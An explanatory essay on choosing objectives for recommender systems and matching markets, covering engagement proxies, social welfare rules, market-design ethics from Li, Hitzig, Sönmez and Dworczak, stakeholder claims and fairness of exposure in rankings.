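# Choosing objectives for recommender systems and matching markets: the ethical design problems

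## What an objective is, and why choosing one is a moral choice

A recommender system is software that chooses which few of a large number of posts, videos, songs or products to show a particular person, and in what order. The Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage and Google News are examples. A matching market pairs people with places, or with each other, where money does not decide who gets what. Examples include matching children with schools, new doctors with hospitals, and donated kidneys with patients. Both need an objective, which is the quantity or rule the system uses to rank possible outcomes and pick one. A video site might rank videos by how long a viewer is likely to watch them. A school district might look for an assignment in which no child loses a seat to someone with a weaker claim to it.

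Somebody has to choose that objective, and the choice is partly technical and partly moral, because it determines whose interests matter, what counts as good for those people, and what the system will sacrifice when two good things conflict.

### How a recommender system works

Platforms keep the details of their algorithms private, but the general design is known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company blog posts, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents, and repeatedly found the same stages.

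The process starts with everything the platform could show. Automated filters remove items that break its rules. A fast, rough algorithm then cuts what remains, possibly millions of items, down to 500 or so plausible candidates. For each candidate, a more demanding model predicts the probability that this user would like it, comment on it or share it. The system combines those predictions into a single score for each item and sorts the items from highest to lowest. A last pass adjusts the order, for instance to stop one author or one news story from filling the screen.

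The objective enters at the combining step. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share)

Each Pr is a machine-learning model's prediction from records of past behaviour, which engineers can check against what users go on to do. Each w is a weight that sets how much one response counts relative to another, such as a comment relative to a like, and engineers have no comparable way to check it. Some companies let an algorithm find the weights that best raise one overriding measure, such as the share of users who keep coming back, but somebody still has to choose that measure. Real formulas also include terms for things other than user responses, such as the probability that an item is low-quality news, and Thorburn and colleagues know of no platform that ranks on user responses alone.

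This design is still in use. The trade site PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) that X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026. X says the system gathers posts from inside and outside a user's network, predicts responses to them, and ranks them by a weighted combination of the predictions.

### How a matching market works

Ordinary markets use prices to decide who gets scarce goods, but doing this for some goods raises legal and ethical objections. *Stable allocations and the practice of market design* (Nobel Prize Committee, 2012) gives school places and human organs as examples.

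In a matching market, participants report a ranking of the options they would accept, and the institutions on the other side have a ranking of the participants. An institution's ranking may express preferences, such as a hospital's preference for training one doctor over another, or priorities, which are claims that a rule grants in advance, for example to children who live near a school. A fixed procedure then turns all the rankings into an assignment.

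The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) does this for new doctors in the United States. According to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026), 48,050 applicants submitted ranked lists for 44,344 positions in March 2026, so at least 3,706 of them could not get a position. The procedure, a version of what economists call deferred acceptance, begins with an applicant's first choice. NRMP's *The Matching Algorithm* explains that a training programme that has also ranked the applicant provisionally holds a place for them if it has room, or if it prefers them to somebody it is already holding. Anyone who loses a provisional place moves on to the next choice on their list. Once the procedure has worked through every list, the provisional matches become final and binding.

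New York City uses similar inputs to assign school places. New York City Public Schools' *The Match* lists four factors: the family's ranked choices, the number of seats, the child's priority group at each school programme, and the programme's admissions method. Everyone in priority group 1 gets an offer before anyone in group 2. When a group has more children than seats, most programmes order the children by a random number. Each applicant receives this number on starting the application, according to New York City Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions*. Some middle and high schools rank children on academic records or auditions instead.

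The history of the doctors' match suggests that a procedure like this can favour one side. Before 1997 the hospitals made the offers and the applicants held or refused them, and critics complained that this favoured the hospitals. They were right. Mathematicians had proved in 1962 that the side making the offers does at least as well as it would if the other side made them. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2012) gives an example with three doctors and three hospitals, in which doctors 2 and 3 swap hospitals when the other side makes the offers, even though everyone's preference lists stay the same. The economists Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned the match to run on applicants' offers, which put the applicants' interests ahead of the hospitals'.

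### What the two have in common

Both kinds of system distribute something scarce by a rule that somebody chose in advance. Places are scarce, and so is attention. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites Instagram's report that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. A user never sees a post that the ranking puts in the other 70%. Small changes to the rule can also have large effects on whose posts people see. In a simplified simulation of a post spreading through a network, Narayanan found that cutting the chance of seeing it by 10% barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. He puts no weight on the exact numbers, but the result shows how hard it can be to predict the effects of an adjustment.

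People make the judgement when they set a recommender's weights or draw up a school system's priority groups, and the resulting rule then applies to everyone. No employee separately decides that a charity's appeal will reach two hundred people, or that a certain child will go to her fourth-choice school.

Recommenders and matching markets also differ. People in a matching market state their rankings, whereas the designers of a recommender mostly infer users' rankings from their behaviour. A user can also scroll past a bad recommendation, while a doctor has to work at the hospital they are matched with.

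### Objectives and proxies

The common vocabulary for discussing objectives in recommender systems comes from a survey, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022). Its twenty-one authors came from universities, civil society groups, the BBC and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify, and they aimed more at a shared language than a complete review. They use "values" for whatever a person or group considers important in life, and "stakeholders" for everyone the design affects, including people who never use the platform. The journal version, published in 2024, lists thirty-two values under six themes, with examples ranging from privacy and entertainment to duty and environmental sustainability. The list came from earlier compilations and a workshop of about forty people, almost all based in the United States. Stray and colleagues anticipated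 this slant and tried to offset it by drawing on African philosophy and feminist ethics, among other sources.

They define engagement as the things users do in the normal course of using a platform, such as clicking, replying and viewing, that people think correlate with value to somebody. Because correlating with value is weaker than being valuable, engagement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about.

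Designers have a good reason to use proxies. A company may want happy users, advertising revenue or even a healthier public debate, but Narayanan argues in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay that none of those goals helps an algorithm decide which post to show one user at one moment. Engagement does, because it can be measured for every post straight away. But a system ranks only by its proxy, so if the designer cares about satisfaction and the system ranks by clicks, clicks are the objective. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which led to many misleading and sexualised thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time.

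A proxy can also treat people unequally without anyone intending it. Stray and colleagues give the example of using time spent on a page to measure satisfaction. If older people read more slowly, this will overstate their satisfaction, and a team that trusts the measure will be slow to notice when it is serving older readers badly.

The habit of treating behaviour as the truth about what people want has lasted. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, complain that researchers keep refining models built on that assumption. They cite a review of research on how to evaluate recommenders, where one would expect the most care, which found that 32% of papers used a single measure of success and over 70% used three or fewer. They recommend, among other things, stating explicitly what individual or social goal a system is for. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations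 in activity-travel behavior* (2026) still calls measures based on clicks and similar behaviour the dominant way to evaluate recommenders. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) describes engagement as the typical target, sometimes pursued at the expense of an organisation's or a society's wider aims.

So an objective can fail because the proxy no longer tracks the aim, which better measurement can expose. It can also fail because the aim itself was wrong. This second problem is easier to see if we assume that measurement is perfect.

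### One slot and three viewers

A platform has two videos and must choose one to show to every viewer. The numbers below are exactly how much each video is worth to each viewer.

| | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Viewer 3 | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video X | 7 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Video Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

Nearly everyone accepts Pareto efficiency as a test. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no available change would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The test helps rule out bad options. A third video worth 6, 6 and 0 would fail, because switching to X would help two viewers and hurt nobody. But X and Y both pass, because moving from X to Y hurts viewers 1 and 2, and moving back hurts viewer 3.

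To go further, the platform needs what economists call a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's welfare into one ranking of outcomes. Social choice theory covers such rules, along with voting and other ways of getting from individual preferences to a collective decision (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). The simplest rule adds up everyone's welfare, which puts X ahead, 14 to 12. Another rule, maximin, ranks outcomes by the welfare of whoever is worst off in each, so Y comes first, 4 to 0.

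The argument for the sum is that two people gain 3 each from X while one person loses 4, and it is hard to see why a unit of benefit should matter less because of who receives it. The worst-off rule is appealing because X leaves viewer 3 with nothing, while the people who lose out under Y still do reasonably well. Each rule also has uncomfortable results in extreme cases. Maximizing the sum would leave viewer 3 with nothing every day for a year, so long as the totals came out ahead. The worst-off rule would still favor Y if X were worth 700 to each of the other two.

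Some rules fall in between. Suppose the platform adds up the square roots of the values, so that a gain raises the total more when it goes to someone who has little. X then scores about 5.3 and Y scores 6, so the platform shows Y. Other rules raise each value to a different power p before adding, and p = 1 gives the plain sum. As p falls from 1, the choice switches from X to Y at about 0.72. Observing the viewers more closely would not reveal the right p, because people who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about which video to show.

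The philosopher John Rawls is usually cited in support of giving priority to the worst-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out that his principle covers "primary goods", things like rights, opportunities and income that people need whatever their plans, and that economists took some time to notice this. A designer who quotes Rawls to justify equalising satisfaction with a video feed overstates Rawls's support, because his principle is not about satisfaction.

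The table also makes the large assumption that one viewer's 4 means the same as another's. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) introduces the theory that permits such comparisons. Changing how we read one viewer's numbers can change which option wins. If we double viewer 3's numbers, as if that viewer had used a narrower scale than the others, Y wins the sum by 16 to 14. If we instead add 10 to viewer 3's numbers, X still wins the sum, but it now wins under the worst-off rule too, because viewers 1 and 2 have become the worst-off. This is because the sum depends on how differences compare between people, while the worst-off rule depends on how levels compare.

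Now suppose the platform can see only clicks, as a proxy for value, and each viewer clicks on anything worth more than 3 to them. Y gets three clicks and X gets two, so Y gets the slot. If the platform instead counts minutes watched, and viewers watch in proportion to how much they value a video, X gets the slot. An engineer who switched from clicks to watch time because the data were cleaner would reverse the outcome for viewer 3 without considering fairness.

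A real feed could often remove the conflict between these viewers by showing X to the first two and Y to the third. Stray and colleagues similarly note that better recommendations for one user need not mean worse ones for another, but that items and the people who make them necessarily compete for attention. Personalisation therefore leaves the makers of X and Y in conflict. It also doesn't help two families who want the last seat in a school.

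### The questions a designer faces

Stray and colleagues argue that designers must do more than avoid harm, because a system that ranks things has to rank them by something. A rule against promoting falsehoods, for example, does not determine which true stories a news recommender should put first. Designers also cannot leave the whole matter to a user vote, since somebody must first decide what is on the ballot and whose votes count. Stray and colleagues conclude that no method of ethics is entirely value-neutral. They offer no procedure for deciding which values should come first, given the needs of everyone affected, and call this a major open problem.

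The three viewers show what such a procedure would have to cover. Who picks the rule: the company, the viewers or a regulator? Do only the viewers count, or also the people who made the two videos and others who never watch either but are affected? Does a 7 stand for a click, a survey answer, or what the viewer would think of the evening a month later? When the interests that count conflict, how much should the other two viewers lose for the sake of viewer 3? Once X is in the slot, what evidence could show that it was the wrong choice?

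## How far a designer should take a moral position

An engineer may be able to calculate what every possible ranking rule would do for the three viewers, but that skill gives the engineer no special authority on how much viewer 3 should count. Somebody has to decide that before the system can pick a video, and it is tempting to leave the decision to the engineer.

Economists have argued about this most directly in market design, the branch of economics concerned with the rules for systems such as school assignment, kidney exchange and radio spectrum auctions. Much of the argument refers back to a simple model that Shengwu Li (2017) used in *Ethics and Market Design* to separate the designer's job from the moralist's.

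### What a design does and how good that is

Li starts with a set of possible designs, D, and a set of consequences, C. A function f: D → C gives the consequence of each design. He uses "consequence" very broadly. The consequences of a carbon permit market include the Earth's temperature in two thousand years, and those of a kidney exchange include the health of people who never take part in it. A value function v: C → J assigns each consequence a moral judgement, such as that it would be desirable or that we have a duty to bring it about. To judge a design d, we work out v(f(d)).

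In this view, economists study f and ethicists study v. In the two-video example, f gives the numbers in the table, and v determines whether to add them up or look at the worst-off viewer.

In practice economists usually choose v themselves, using preference utilitarianism. This is the view that only people's welfare matters, that a person's welfare consists in getting what they prefer, and that we should satisfy preferences as much as possible overall. Li thinks it became the default for mostly good reasons. Welfare almost always matters, and people often know what is good for them better than a designer does. Preferences are already in nearly every economic model, so economists can apply this view without adding anything to the model, and they have a well-defined quantity to maximise.

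He argues only that preference utilitarianism isn't obviously true, not that it is false. In a survey of staff at 99 leading philosophy departments, 24% accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Since preference utilitarianism is one of those theories, at most 24% could have accepted it. The survey is weak evidence about what is right, but decent evidence that a designer who assumes preference utilitarianism is taking a disputed moral position. Many officials also reject the view, so advice that depends on it may not persuade them.

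### What preferences leave out

Li gives three kinds of case that the default handles badly. In one, a desperately poor person sells something at a very low price. Both parties agree to the sale and both gain, so it is a Pareto improvement, but many people still think the buyer has done something wrong. A preference utilitarian can regret the seller's poverty, but has trouble explaining why it is wrong to profit from it, or to build a market where such bargains are common. Banning the sale would leave the seller even poorer, which is a serious reason not to ban it, but that doesn't explain away the judgement that the buyer behaved badly.

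Another case concerns what a good means to people. New York's Public Theater puts on free Shakespeare in Central Park, and some people pay others to queue on their behalf. Li draws on the philosopher Michael Sandel's view that this spoils an event meant as the city's gift to itself. A preference utilitarian could add people's preferences about social norms to the model. But the designer would then also have to predict which norms each design would produce, and the model would lose the simplicity that made it attractive. Sometimes a simple prohibition works better. Stanford's economics department, despite its expertise in auctions, lets graduate students pick their offices in turn and allows no payments.

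The last case matters most for recommender systems. Li thinks that even if a university could predict students' course preferences from their demographics so accurately that it had no need to ask, it should still let them choose, because it is valuable for students to be responsible for their own course load. Each student could end up with the same courses either way, so the difference must lie in the procedure. He therefore changes the value function to v: D × C → J, which judges a design together with its consequence. He notes in a footnote that counting the procedure as part of the consequence would have the same effect. Under both formulations, two designs can give everyone the same thing and still deserve different judgments.

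*Visibly Fair Mechanisms* (2025) also gives two reasons for a designer to collect preferences. Asking people what they want is often part of the institution's purpose, and a mechanism that collects no preferences cannot systematically pick the allocations people prefer. Accurate prediction would weaken the second reason but not the first. A feed that infers everything from behaviour is much like Li's imaginary university, but its predictions are less accurate.

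### Informed neutrality

Li advises designers not to wait for the correct moral theory, even if preference utilitarianism is not enough. Philosophical disputes rarely end, economists have no special talent for settling them, and engineers have built good bridges without a theory of ethics.

Some moral disagreements are about f. Someone may call a market in kidneys exploitative because she expects the price to be low and only poor people to sell. If the price turned out to be high and well-off people sold too, she might change her mind. Mathematics can also rule out some moral positions. An official may believe that a school system has a duty to be Pareto-efficient for students and also free of justified envy, which means that no child wants a place held by someone with lower priority for it. No procedure can guarantee both, so there can't be a duty to provide both, though the proof doesn't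 establish which one to give up.

Li also thinks designers cannot ignore ethics. There are far too many possible designs to study them all, so designers need some idea of what a good one looks like. Those who don't state their criteria will fall back on familiar ones, such as revenue. He therefore adds a middle step:

g: D × C → I, and then v: I → J

An intermediate judgement about a design might be that it maximises welfare and respects individual liberty but fails to protect privacy. Most moral theories give weight to some features of this kind, even when they differ on how much each one counts. Designers should define the features precisely and work out which designs have them. Policymakers, the people affected and ethicists should make the final decision about how to weigh them. Li calls this informed neutrality between reasonable ethical positions.

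He illustrates this with a conversation. Solomon, an official, wants an auction that is efficient and also raises money for the seller. A utilitarian adviser tells him to first decide how much more a dollar is worth in the seller's hands than in a buyer's. Solomon has no idea how to do that. A neutral adviser instead tells him that a minimum price will raise revenue, up to a point, but will sometimes leave the item unsold. The utilitarian later suggests increasing competition by handicapping the stronger bidder, who would have to bid $110 to beat the weaker bidder's $100. Solomon thinks this sounds unfair. The neutral adviser explains that it is unfair in one sense, because it treats the bidders differently, and fairer in another, because it brings their expected gains closer together. He then asks Solomon which kind of fairness he cares about.

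### Who writes the list of properties

Solomon chooses from a list that somebody else drew up. In *The normative gap*, Zoë Hitzig (2019) argues that many moral judgments can enter unnoticed while the list is being drawn up. Her subject is mechanism design, the mathematical theory of writing rules so that people with their own interests and private information produce an intended result. Her main example is Boston, where economists helped replace the algorithm that assigned children to public schools.

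She relies on two ideas from outside economics. One is the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory, which political philosophers usually trace to Rawls. Ideal theory is about what justice would require in favourable conditions, where people generally comply with just principles. Non-ideal theory is about what to do in a society that already contains injustice. The two can lead to conflicting recommendations. For example, a rule that ignores race might suit a city that had never segregated its schools, but it might leave the results of segregation in place in a city that had.

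The other idea is performativity, a term that sociologists of economics, following Michel Callon, use for the way economic models help create the things they describe. A school district that adopts an algorithm built on ranked lists and priority groups will have to get its families to submit ranked lists. Its officials may then start to discuss fairness in terms of priority groups, because those are what the algorithm can use.

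Hitzig argues that mechanism design can put an elaborate ideal theory of justice into practice. When it does, a "normative gap" opens between what policymakers wanted and what the design pursues. The result is what she calls depoliticisation, in which people find it harder to criticise the policy on moral grounds because a moral decision looks like a technical one.

If a city gives priority to children who live near a school, and its neighbourhoods are segregated, an assignment can eliminate justified envy and still keep every school segregated. A parent who objects because she lives too far away to get her child into a school has no justified envy by the definition, although she may have an excellent objection to the priorities.

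The choice of properties takes sides to some extent. Li is neutral between the properties on the list, but he more or less concedes that the list was incomplete. In 2017 he named protection from exploitation, privacy, simplicity and individual liberty as properties that still needed useful formal definitions. Until that work exists, an official who asks for advice will hear mostly about efficiency, with very little on exploitation.

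Li's remedy is to keep adding to the list, and economists have done some of this. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez formalise what an institution might want from the make-up of the group it selects, including when people belong to several relevant groups at once, in *Distributional Preferences for Market Design* (2026). They show that, under certain conditions, exactly one selection rule wastes no places, does as well as possible on the group's make-up and avoids justified envy. A school that wants a mixed intake can therefore specify precisely what it wants. But the theorem takes the priorities as given, and Hitzig's worry also applies to where those priorities come from.

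### Starting from the institution's own goals

In *Minimalist Market Design*, Tayfun Sönmez (2023) tries to keep the economist's values out of the design in a different way. He developed his method as an outsider whom nobody had hired, trying to persuade officials to change systems they were often happy with. The designer first finds out what goals the institution is meant to serve, often from its history and the people who run it, and then checks whether the current rules achieve them. If they don't, the designer finds the exact cause and changes only that.

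Designers have reason for restraint because old institutions may contain knowledge that an outsider lacks. A feature that looks pointless may serve a purpose. Sönmez cites G. K. Chesterton's advice that nobody should remove a fence across a road before finding out why it is there.

The goals can concern the procedure itself rather than its outcomes. When England reformed school admissions in 2007, it required procedures to be strategy-proof, meaning that no family could gain by misreporting its preferences. The education secretary, Alan Johnson, complained that the old procedure forced parents to play an "admissions game" with their children's future. On Sönmez's reading, ministers wanted families to be able to report their preferences honestly without losing out, and they wanted this for its own sake, whether or not it changed which schools children attended.

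In his first draft, from February 2023, Sönmez answers Hitzig directly. In ordinary mechanism design, the economist meets the officials' requirements and then uses any remaining freedom to maximise an objective function, which the economist may well have chosen. The choice of function can determine a lot that the officials never considered. Sönmez instead turns the officials' own goals into precise requirements and looks for every rule that satisfies them. If only one does, the economist has no choice left to make based on their own values. If several do, the economist should show officials all of them, or at least a representative range.

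He thinks Boston made its choice in roughly this way. Officials cared most about strategy-proofness, which two candidate procedures offered. Of these, they chose the one that prevents justified envy and is easier to explain, giving up Pareto efficiency. This looks much like Solomon's conversation with the neutral adviser, yet Hitzig uses Boston as a warning.

The disagreement is about how to translate a city's goals into formal requirements. Sönmez can show that a rule follows from a set of such requirements. He needs a further argument, which no theorem could supply, that the requirements captured what Boston wanted from its schools after court-ordered desegregation and riots over busing.

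Hitzig's claim that design can shield a policy from criticism is plausible, but Boston also provides an example of formal analysis exposing officials to criticism. On paper, Boston gave children priority for half the seats at their neighbourhood schools from 1999 to 2013, but a detail of how the software processed applications almost entirely cancelled the policy. Economists showed this in public testimony, and the superintendent then told the school committee that carrying on was "not a good option".

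### When the institution's goals are unjust

A method that serves an institution's goals is only as good as those goals. Sönmez limits himself to "legitimate" goals. He defines these in the 2023 draft as the stated or implied public objectives of democratically elected officials, and in the October 2025 version as goals that people can discuss publicly. Neither definition excludes unjust goals that officials defend openly, as elected politicians in the American South defended school segregation for decades.

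Sönmez says that he intends the method for honest elected officials who sincerely want to improve their institutions, and that he would not count a malicious official's use of it as minimalist market design. But this gives a designer no way to recognise a bad goal held by an honest official.

He handles hidden goals better. An institution may have features that serve purposes nobody would admit to, and a minimal reform could preserve those features. So when several designs meet the legitimate goals, he recommends describing all of them, including those that remove the suspect features. Officials who want to keep such a feature then have to do so openly.

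The philosopher Alison Jaggar, writing about ideal and non-ideal reasoning, holds that a method fails worst when it produces principles that make injustice look legitimate. A minimal repair risks this when it makes a bad system run smoothly. If a segregated school district replaced a confusing assignment procedure with a strategy-proof one, the new procedure would be clearer and easier to defend, but the schools would still be segregated.

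Li has more room to object, because his neutrality covers only reasonable positions, meaning, roughly, those that are coherent, weigh recognised values intelligibly and change in response to good reasons. He also observes that economists who study online platforms don't treat racist preferences as equally worthy of satisfaction. A designer who followed Li could turn away the segregated district. But calling the district's position unreasonable is itself a moral position, and a designer who is never willing to take one will sometimes help with terrible things.

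### Putting inequality into the objective

Piotr Dworczak (2024), in *Inequality and Market Design*, is much more open about values. He points out that economists have mostly studied how to maximise revenue or efficiency, while governments keep adopting policies that serve neither goal, such as rent control, food subsidies and lotteries for hiking permits. Economists tend to call these policies mistakes, and the textbook advice is to redistribute money and then let markets work. That advice assumes the government knows who needs the money, which it often doesn't. Dworczak proposes including the concern about inequality in the objective and working out which rules best meet it.

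His model gives each person a value r, the most they would pay for the good, and a welfare weight λ, the social value of giving them a dollar. The weight is higher for people who are poor or otherwise have a stronger claim. Someone who gets the good with probability x and pays t adds λ(rx − t) to total welfare. The designer cannot observe anyone's λ, and people would not report it honestly if a high λ got them a better deal. But if people who would pay little tend to be poor, r carries some information about λ. The average weight among people willing to pay r is denoted λ(r).

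Take the simplest version, in which r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight is 1, and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue. After allowing for the effect on what other people pay, the value of serving someone with willingness to pay r is

V(r) = ∫ᵣ¹ λ(s) ds + 2r − 1

The slope of V is 2 − λ(r). If no weight λ(r) exceeds 2, serving someone who would pay more is never worse, and a single price is the best rule. Where λ(r) exceeds 2, V falls, and the designer would like to favour the people in that range who would pay less, but can't give them a better chance of the good without tempting others to imitate them. For some production costs, the best rule then offers a choice between getting the good for certain at a high price and having a chance of it at a lower one.

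Even when a single price is best, it usually differs from the efficient price. The formula is

p = c + (1 − Λ)(1 − p)

where c is the cost of a unit and Λ is the average weight of the people who buy at price p. Suppose, for illustration, that people would pay anything from $0 to $100, that a unit costs $25, and that λ falls steadily from 2 at the bottom to 0 at the top. The efficient price is $25, but the formula gives $50. Half the population buys instead of three-quarters, and the profit pays everyone $12.50. Someone who would have paid at most $20 is $12.50 better off, and someone who would have paid $60 is $12.50 worse off. If we count all dollars equally, the total gain falls from about $28 a head to $25. With Dworczak's weights it rises from about $14 to about $17.

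Solomon can't avoid using weights, though he would protest that he doesn't know them. The efficient price of $25 comes from the same formula with every weight set to 1, so an economist who recommends it has chosen the weights for Solomon without asking him. Dworczak's results help him a little. To know that a single price is best, he only has to judge whether any weight is more than twice the average, but he needs to know more to set the price.

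The economist can therefore combine Dworczak's approach with Li's by calculating the best rule for several sets of weights and letting an accountable official choose. The weights can't capture moral concerns unrelated to how much each person gains. In the fire-sale case, a high weight on the poor seller makes the sale look even better, unless another design would get the seller a higher price.

### When the designer works for the company that profits

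Li leaves the final judgement to policymakers partly because they often have to answer to the people affected. In a company, the managers who weigh the values also gain from the result. An engineer on a social media feed may find that giving comments more weight makes users angrier and raises advertising revenue. If she reports both effects neutrally and leaves the decision to her employer, she has followed Li's division of labour, but her employer will probably choose the revenue, and the users may never learn that there was a choice.

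They would also struggle to find out, because the company usually controls the evidence about f. Parents can read their city's priority rules, and outside economists can test them, as they did in Boston, but outsiders seldom see the experiments a platform runs on its users.

Outside pressure sometimes works. Sönmez describes a study which found that Airbnb hosts were about 16% less likely to accept booking requests from guests with African American-sounding names. The researchers suggested hiding cues to a guest's race, and after bad publicity Airbnb stopped showing hosts a guest's photo before they confirmed a booking. At Uber, outside researchers found that drivers cancelled more often on passengers with such names. A later experiment with the company's own research team closed the gap by showing passengers' star ratings in larger type. As of September 2025, Uber had not said publicly whether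 it kept the change. Both fixes were cheap and left the business model alone, so they are poor evidence of what a company will do when fairness is expensive.

Hitzig later faced this problem as a researcher at OpenAI, where she spent two years working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She resigned in February 2026 when it introduced advertisements in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she does not think advertising is wrong in itself, since models are expensive to run. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports that she doubted the company would keep its promises. Users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising based on these disclosures could manipulate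 them.

Her objection is that a company can replace a decent objective with a more profitable one after the design is finished. A designer inside the company can argue, refuse the work or leave. Neutrality would be a reasonable policy there only if somebody outside the company had the power to hold it to its objective and enough information to notice when that objective changed.

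## Deciding whose interests count

Anyone who wants a system to increase welfare has to decide whose welfare to include. In the doctors' match, the main parties are easy to identify because applicants and hospitals both submit lists. With a recommender, only one person is looking at the screen, and researchers have mostly judged these systems by what that person gets. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, describe the focus on that person as almost exclusive. Platforms encourage this focus with labels like "Recommended for you", although they routinely weigh other interests and are often reluctant to discuss them.

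### Who can gain or lose

The most obvious people to add are those who supply the content or goods. Burke and colleagues also include people affected less directly, such as a songwriter who earns royalties when a service recommends someone else's recording of their song. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) adds the people an item is about.

| Party | Example | What they can lose |
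|---|---|---|
| Users | A listener on a music service | Time, enjoyment, privacy |
| Makers | A musician, a seller, a job applicant in a ranked list | Audience, income, reputation |
| People behind the makers | A songwriter | Royalties |
| People affected by users' choices | Children whose teacher picks from recommended books | A good choice made on their behalf |
| People an item is about | A community in a news story | Reputation, safety |
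| The platform | Its owners and staff | Revenue, or the whole business |
| Society | People who never use the service | Herd immunity, if falsehoods about vaccines spread |

The best-known philosophical account, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi's *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, uses a shorter list of parties: users, providers, the system and society. A recommender can harm any of them by lowering their welfare or violating their rights, either immediately or by exposing them to a risk. For example, a bad recommendation immediately lowers a user's welfare, while careless security puts the user's right to privacy at risk. The three philosophers then discuss only welfare, on the grounds that engineers find it easier to build consequences into a system, but they don't claim that rights matter less.

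Their main argument is that a recommender designed only for users already trades the parties' interests against each other, without making the trade-off visible. Online shops often rank slow-selling products higher than their own models of the shopper's taste would justify. This is a bias if only the shopper's interests count, but if the shop's count too, it may reflect a legitimate interest in selling more of a large catalogue. One can then ask how much the shopper should lose for the shop's benefit.

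Milano and colleagues admit that counting everyone's interests is difficult. A family may share one account, so the preferences the system satisfies may not belong to any one person. A musician's streams and a listener's enjoyment have no common unit. Most users are also members of society, so a shopper can want both a cheap plastic product and less plastic in the sea. And nobody can trace every effect of recommending a song. Designers therefore have to limit which interests and effects they count, and should explain where they set the limit and why.

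According to Milano and colleagues, the music service Spotify pools subscription money and divides it among artists by their number of streams. Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each, all of which goes to artists. One plays a pop star 90 times, and the other plays a jazz trio 10 times. The star gets $18 and the trio gets $2, even though the trio's listener paid half the total. The trio and its listener both have reason to complain, and a recommender that sends heavy listeners to the star strengthens their complaint.

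### What gives someone a claim

The simplest reason to count a party's interests is that the system affects them. This is a good reason to look at those interests, but it applies to almost everyone and doesn't establish what anyone owes the people affected. For example, a bookshop that loses customers to Amazon is badly affected by Amazon's recommendations. The bookshop's loss is real, and a government may have reason to care about it, but it would be odd to conclude that Amazon must recommend worse books.

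Contribution explains some of the difference. A musician supplies what the streaming service sells, and listeners supply money, attention and data, so both have a claim to a fair return that the bookshop lacks. But contribution is a poor test of who counts at all, because it would exclude a new musician who hasn't contributed anything yet and the children in the teacher's class, who never will.

A party may also be unable to leave. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Order of Recommendation Matters* that millions of people make a living from social media content, and that their income depends largely on views and followers, which the recommender influences. A maker who can't easily take an audience elsewhere has less recourse against bad treatment, and is closer to the position of a parent dealing with the only school district in town. This seems to me a reason to hold a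 dominant platform to higher standards, such as consistent rules and warning before it changes them, rather than to give any particular maker more viewers.

Consent, by contrast, weakens complaints. A seller who knowingly joined a site that ranks by price has little reason to object to losing out to cheaper sellers. But the seller has to know the rule, and Burke and colleagues note that platforms may deliberately hide how the ranking works from makers to stop them from gaming it. Consent also means less when the alternative is losing one's income. A user's consent cannot waive the complaint of somebody in a news story who never agreed to anything.

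So a designer should decide whose interests to examine by looking at who is affected. The other considerations help the designer judge how strong each party's complaint is, though they don't produce a set of weights. Ekstrand and colleagues also warn that "stakeholder" is a contested word which hides differences in power. For example, the schoolchild may be listed as a stakeholder but has no say in the list, which the company writes.

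### Fairness of exposure

Researchers have done more to include makers than any other party. A ranking gives makers exposure, the share of users' attention that an item receives from its position. Singh and Joachims (2018) argue in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* that a system has responsibilities to the items it ranks as well as to its users. Their phrase "rights of the items" makes sense only as the rights of the people who made the items, or of the applicants themselves when the system ranks job applicants.

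Their method lets the order vary from one user to the next. The exposure of item i is

Exposure(i) = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that item i appears at rank j, and vⱼ is the share of users who look at rank j. A common assumption is that vⱼ = 1/log₂(1 + j), so the top item gets 1.00, the next 0.63 and the third 0.50. One of the fairness rules they consider makes exposure proportional to relevance:

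Exposure(i) / uᵢ = Exposure(k) / uₖ

Here uᵢ is the item's relevance, the probability that a user would find it relevant. Singh and Joachims mostly apply the rule to the average exposure and relevance of groups, but a group can have one member. The algorithm picks the mix of rankings that serves users best among those that obey the rule.

Take two items with relevance 0.80 and 0.78. Sorting by relevance always puts the first on top, so it gets 1.00 and the second gets 0.63. Together they have 1.63 to share, and the first item's proportional share is 1.63 × 0.80/1.58, or about 0.83. If a fraction q of users see it on top, then

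q + 0.63(1 − q) = 0.83

which gives q ≈ 0.53 when we carry the unrounded figures through. The system should show the first item on top only about 53% of the time.

| | Relevance | Exposure when sorted | Exposure in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Second item | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

The first item's maker bears nearly all of the loss, with 17% less exposure, while the second item's maker gains 28%. Users lose very little, since the sum of each item's exposure times its relevance falls by about 0.27%.

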